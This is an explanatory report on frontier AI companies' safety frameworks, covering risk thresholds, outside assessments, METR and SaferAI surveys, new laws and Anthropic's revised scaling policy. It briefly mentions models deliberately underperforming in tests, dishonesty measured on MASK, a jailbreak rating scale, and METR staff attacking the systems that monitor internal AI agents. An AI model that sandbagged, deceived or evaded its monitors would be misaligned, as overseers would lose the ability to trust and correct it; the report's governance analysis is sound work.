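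The Frontier Model Forum's June report observed that frameworks typically apply two thresholds in sequence, a distinction that METR's nine elements leave out. A model crosses the "enabling capability threshold" when it could help cause extreme harm if the company released it without further safeguards. Meta gives the example of doctoral-level proficiency in biology. Crossing this threshold leads to closer assessment and possibly stronger safeguards, but doesn't by itself stop training or deployment. After adding the safeguards, the company applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether it may continue.

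The second decision is based on what the model can do, how well the company expects its safeguards to work, and how well society could cope. The companies describe it in general terms. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither phrase sets a limit on how much risk may remain, so the decision depends heavily on what the company compares its model with.

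A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, which gives everyone a clear standard. But if a careless rival releases an equally dangerous model, the company may hold back its own model with little benefit to the public. The Forum doubted that companies could keep to fixed baselines without industry-wide or international standards, and noted that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

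The alternative is to consider only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already possible. This avoids pointless restraint but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. In a hypothetical example, a company accepts any model that raises the risk of a biological attack by no more than 5% over what existing models make possible. Ten successive models could each add 5% and pass, together raising the risk by about 63%. If the baseline were fixed, the second model would fail. A single irresponsible release can also shift the baseline for every other company.

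The Forum set out how its six members handle this. Anthropic measures dangerous abilities against a fixed 2023 baseline. If another developer reaches, or is about to reach, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic may reconsider the safeguards it requires, but it would keep more conservative ones than that developer and argue for regulation. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company has released a similar model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. Google says its adoption of its framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

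Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare a model with what is available at the time. Microsoft's comparison includes models whose weights anyone can download, and Meta's includes other frontier models. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools "such as internet search", so it is unclear whether rival models count.

METR's excerpts include two fixed baselines that the Forum missed. Google DeepMind measures one of its cyber thresholds against "2024 AI technology and tooling". OpenAI's revised framework, which METR quotes in its December 2025 edition, measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Like Anthropic, both companies therefore measure at least some dangerous abilities against the technology of a fixed date, and allow flexibility in the safeguards that follow.

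This could lead to different decisions about the same model. If a rival released a model without safeguards that could guide novices through making a biological weapon, an equally capable model from Meta or Microsoft would add little to what was already possible and might not cross their thresholds. A model with the same capabilities would still cross Anthropic's threshold, though Anthropic might then relax its safeguards.

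The Forum left the choice open. It suggested that companies might commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. That would discourage any one company from adopting weaker standards than the rest, but all of them could still lower their standards together.

METR gives all six members the same entry for capability thresholds. A company that measures only marginal risk could eventually accept far more dangerous models without changing its framework, and its entry would stay the same.

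## Mid-2025 to December 2026: outside checks, new laws and revised frameworks

In the decisions described so far, each company tests its own models and judges its own safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from August of that year, covers what outsiders can add. The Forum describes three uses for them:

- *Confirmation* means checking the company's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. They might find, for example, that a cybersecurity exercise tests puzzle-solving rather than the ability to attack real systems.
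- *Robustness* means testing the model by different methods, or trying to break its safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum gives METR's tests of autonomous AI research as an example.
- *Supplementation* means lending the company specialists it lacks, such as biosecurity experts, to help design its internal tests. They add expertise, but they are not there to check the company's claims.

The Forum suggests more outside scrutiny for more dangerous models. Confirmation may be enough for a model far from a capability threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from independent tests. The Forum also says assessors should receive only the information they need. This could make confirmation difficult, because rerunning a test properly may require a near-identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to provide.

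None of this requires a company to accept outside assessors. The Forum describes what its members do or have considered, and says that outside assessments "do not replace" internal ones. For open-ended tests, it accepts assessors from inside the company if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. Its advice doesn't cover audits or legal compliance. An assessor could follow all of it and learn a lot about a model without checking whether the company had kept the promises in its framework.

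METR's accountability element includes compliance because it covers internal governance and public disclosure as well as outside scrutiny. But METR can list a company under this element even if the company involves no outsiders. The passage METR quotes from NAVER describes three internal bodies, and the one from Nvidia describes risk teams and interviews with engineers. In 2023, OpenAI promised independent audits of its risk scorecard. It now says it will use outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

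### The December 2025 count

METR published the fourth edition of its survey on 9 December 2025. It covers the same twelve companies and nine elements as the March edition, but five of the entries below changed hands or grew:

| METR's element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia added |
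| Model deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia added |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |

The total rose from 84 to 89 of 108 possible entries. The Forum's members now have 53 of their 54, and only Amazon's condition for halting development is still missing. The other six companies have 36 of 54.

Some of this apparent progress probably comes from how METR read the documents. METR used updated frameworks from some companies, but Cohere describes the framework METR quotes as "the first published version", and Meta describes its own as "the first iteration". If neither company had changed its text, METR must have classified the same text differently.

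METR now calls its survey "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. METR also prints passages from European and Californian rules next to passages from the companies' own policies, and warns that a gap between the two doesn't necessarily mean a company is breaking the rules. The company may have separate compliance documents, for example, or METR may have missed something.

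### What counts as a promise to halt

The entries on halting in METR's survey reveal little about how strong each commitment is. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are sufficient. G42 is more specific about what triggers each step. It must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of safeguards against misuse, and pause further development of capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. Both companies judge for themselves whether these conditions have been met.

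Google DeepMind instead lists examples of when it would consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". One is that safeguards have reduced the risk to an "appropriate level". Security may also be adequate if it matches what protects other models with similar abilities, which again raises the problem of companies lowering their standards together. The examples imply that a model with unacceptable risk should not be developed further or deployed, but the quoted passages don't state this. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development if its safeguards were not ready, although it allowed itself alternatives. METR gives Google DeepMind the same two entries in both years.

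xAI uses test scores. To be released, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. These limits are more precise than anything in Microsoft's promise. They are also narrow. The first measures how often a model gives an answer it should withhold, which is only part of how dangerous it is, and a model that was dishonest in 49% of the MASK cases would pass the second.

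Nvidia's entry for halting development in METR's table is based on part of a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The quoted passage does not explain when a pause would be necessary, but the table gives it the same weight as Microsoft's promise.

### Scoring the same frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did try to measure the frameworks' strength. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the team from SaferAI scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team published each company's score on each criterion with supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check individual judgements.

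Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
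| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

METR credits the same companies with 89 of 108 possible elements (82%), a much more favorable result. The two results are compatible because METR does not grade the promises. Cohere comes last on both measures, but METR credits six companies with all nine elements, including Anthropic, which got about a third of the marks from SaferAI.

The difference is especially large for accountability. METR finds it in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit, and found that only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a dedicated executive risk officer. They also scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including pausing development, so outsiders cannot predict what a company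 would do.

The researchers acknowledge that they assessed documents rather than what companies do in practice, checked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and used subjective judgement in scoring. One of the study's co-authors, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the risk management framework behind the criteria. The median of 18% therefore shows how far companies are from SaferAI's idea of good practice, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, since at least one company had already written each of the commitments that make it up.

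### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to companies' internal use than to holding companies accountable from outside. By then, two sets of rules already relied on the frameworks for accountability.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must have a framework and, according to the passages in METR's survey, may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This covers both halves of the halting commitment. The company still defines what is acceptable, but it must reassess its framework at least once a year and give the European AI Office an unredacted copy. The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, including efforts to stop a model from deliberately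 underperforming in tests. Five of the twelve frameworks still had no commitment to full elicitation.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. They must also review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Amazon's framework largely leaves out internal use. In the passages METR quotes, the law doesn't require a company to stop at any particular point.

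The Seoul commitments had no penalties. Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as one. The fine makes a published promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to violate than a specific one. A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

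### Anthropic's third version

METR's survey was out of date on Anthropic within eleven weeks of publication. It quotes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept the company's original pledge to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that version with a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision of that rewrite, explains why. The risk to society depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry,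 which it says it "cannot commit to following unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
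- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers the situation that motivated the rewrite, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the decision needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning, including how its safeguards compare with competitors'. METR's 2023 proposal had a similar exception, but only as a last resort.

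The threshold for these promises is also high. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Under version 2.2, a model only had to be able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed that lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

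The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. By 2025 the policy already allowed an exception if rivals were less careful, but version 3 changed the default. Anthropic used to need a reason to continue without the required safeguards. It can now continue in a close race without invoking an exception, unless its argument for doing so depends on its rivals.

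In return, the new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, describing the remaining risk and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important evidence.

METR's table might not reflect any of this, because version 3 still contains conditions for delaying development and deployment, and METR has given other companies entries on the basis of much less. METR has added version 3.4 to its index of company policies, but in November 2026 the December 2025 edition of Common Elements was still the latest in its list of updates.

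A survey of written promises also cannot predict when a company will hold a model back. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections, and possibly for longer if it was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Nine months earlier, it had weakened its written commitment to hold models back, and its chief executive decides whether the current delay continues.

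### From general surveys to particular risks and companies

The Forum has not revised its general account of frameworks either. Its listed publications for 2026 are mostly about particular dangers. It published a report on managing cyber risks within frameworks in February, then briefs on the security of AI agents, testing models in several languages, and agents that use biological tools. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argued that these are three separate tasks, and that a single mechanism for all three could be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

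The Frontier Model Forum's newest project is a scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes scores for how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If the ratings are similar, companies will have a common measure for one part of a decision that their frameworks still describe with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently".

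METR moved in the opposite direction, from studying twelve companies' documents to working in detail inside a few companies. Its updates include five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. At both companies, they found new vulnerabilities that no one could have found by reading a published framework.

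*研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes METR's latest review, an assessment of about eleven weeks using internal data that Anthropic provided voluntarily. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for information and remove unpublished material from the final text. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks perhaps twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping with the research.

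This is close to one of Anthropic's tests for a highly capable model. It doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that threshold, which concerns AI capabilities as a whole and also requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further. Outsiders will find this hard to judge because, according to METR's researchers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered most to their conclusions.

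### Auditors by the end of the year

More companies may soon have outside reviewers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (republished in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

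The timetable goes further than the Forum did in 2025, when it left auditing out of its report and let companies decide when outside assessments were appropriate. It also covers Nvidia, whose framework METR had credited with accountability based only on internal arrangements. But the auditors will start a month before the standards for internal controls are due, and the accord behind the timetable is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, are not among the six companies.

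Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, whatever the developer's framework said about halting.
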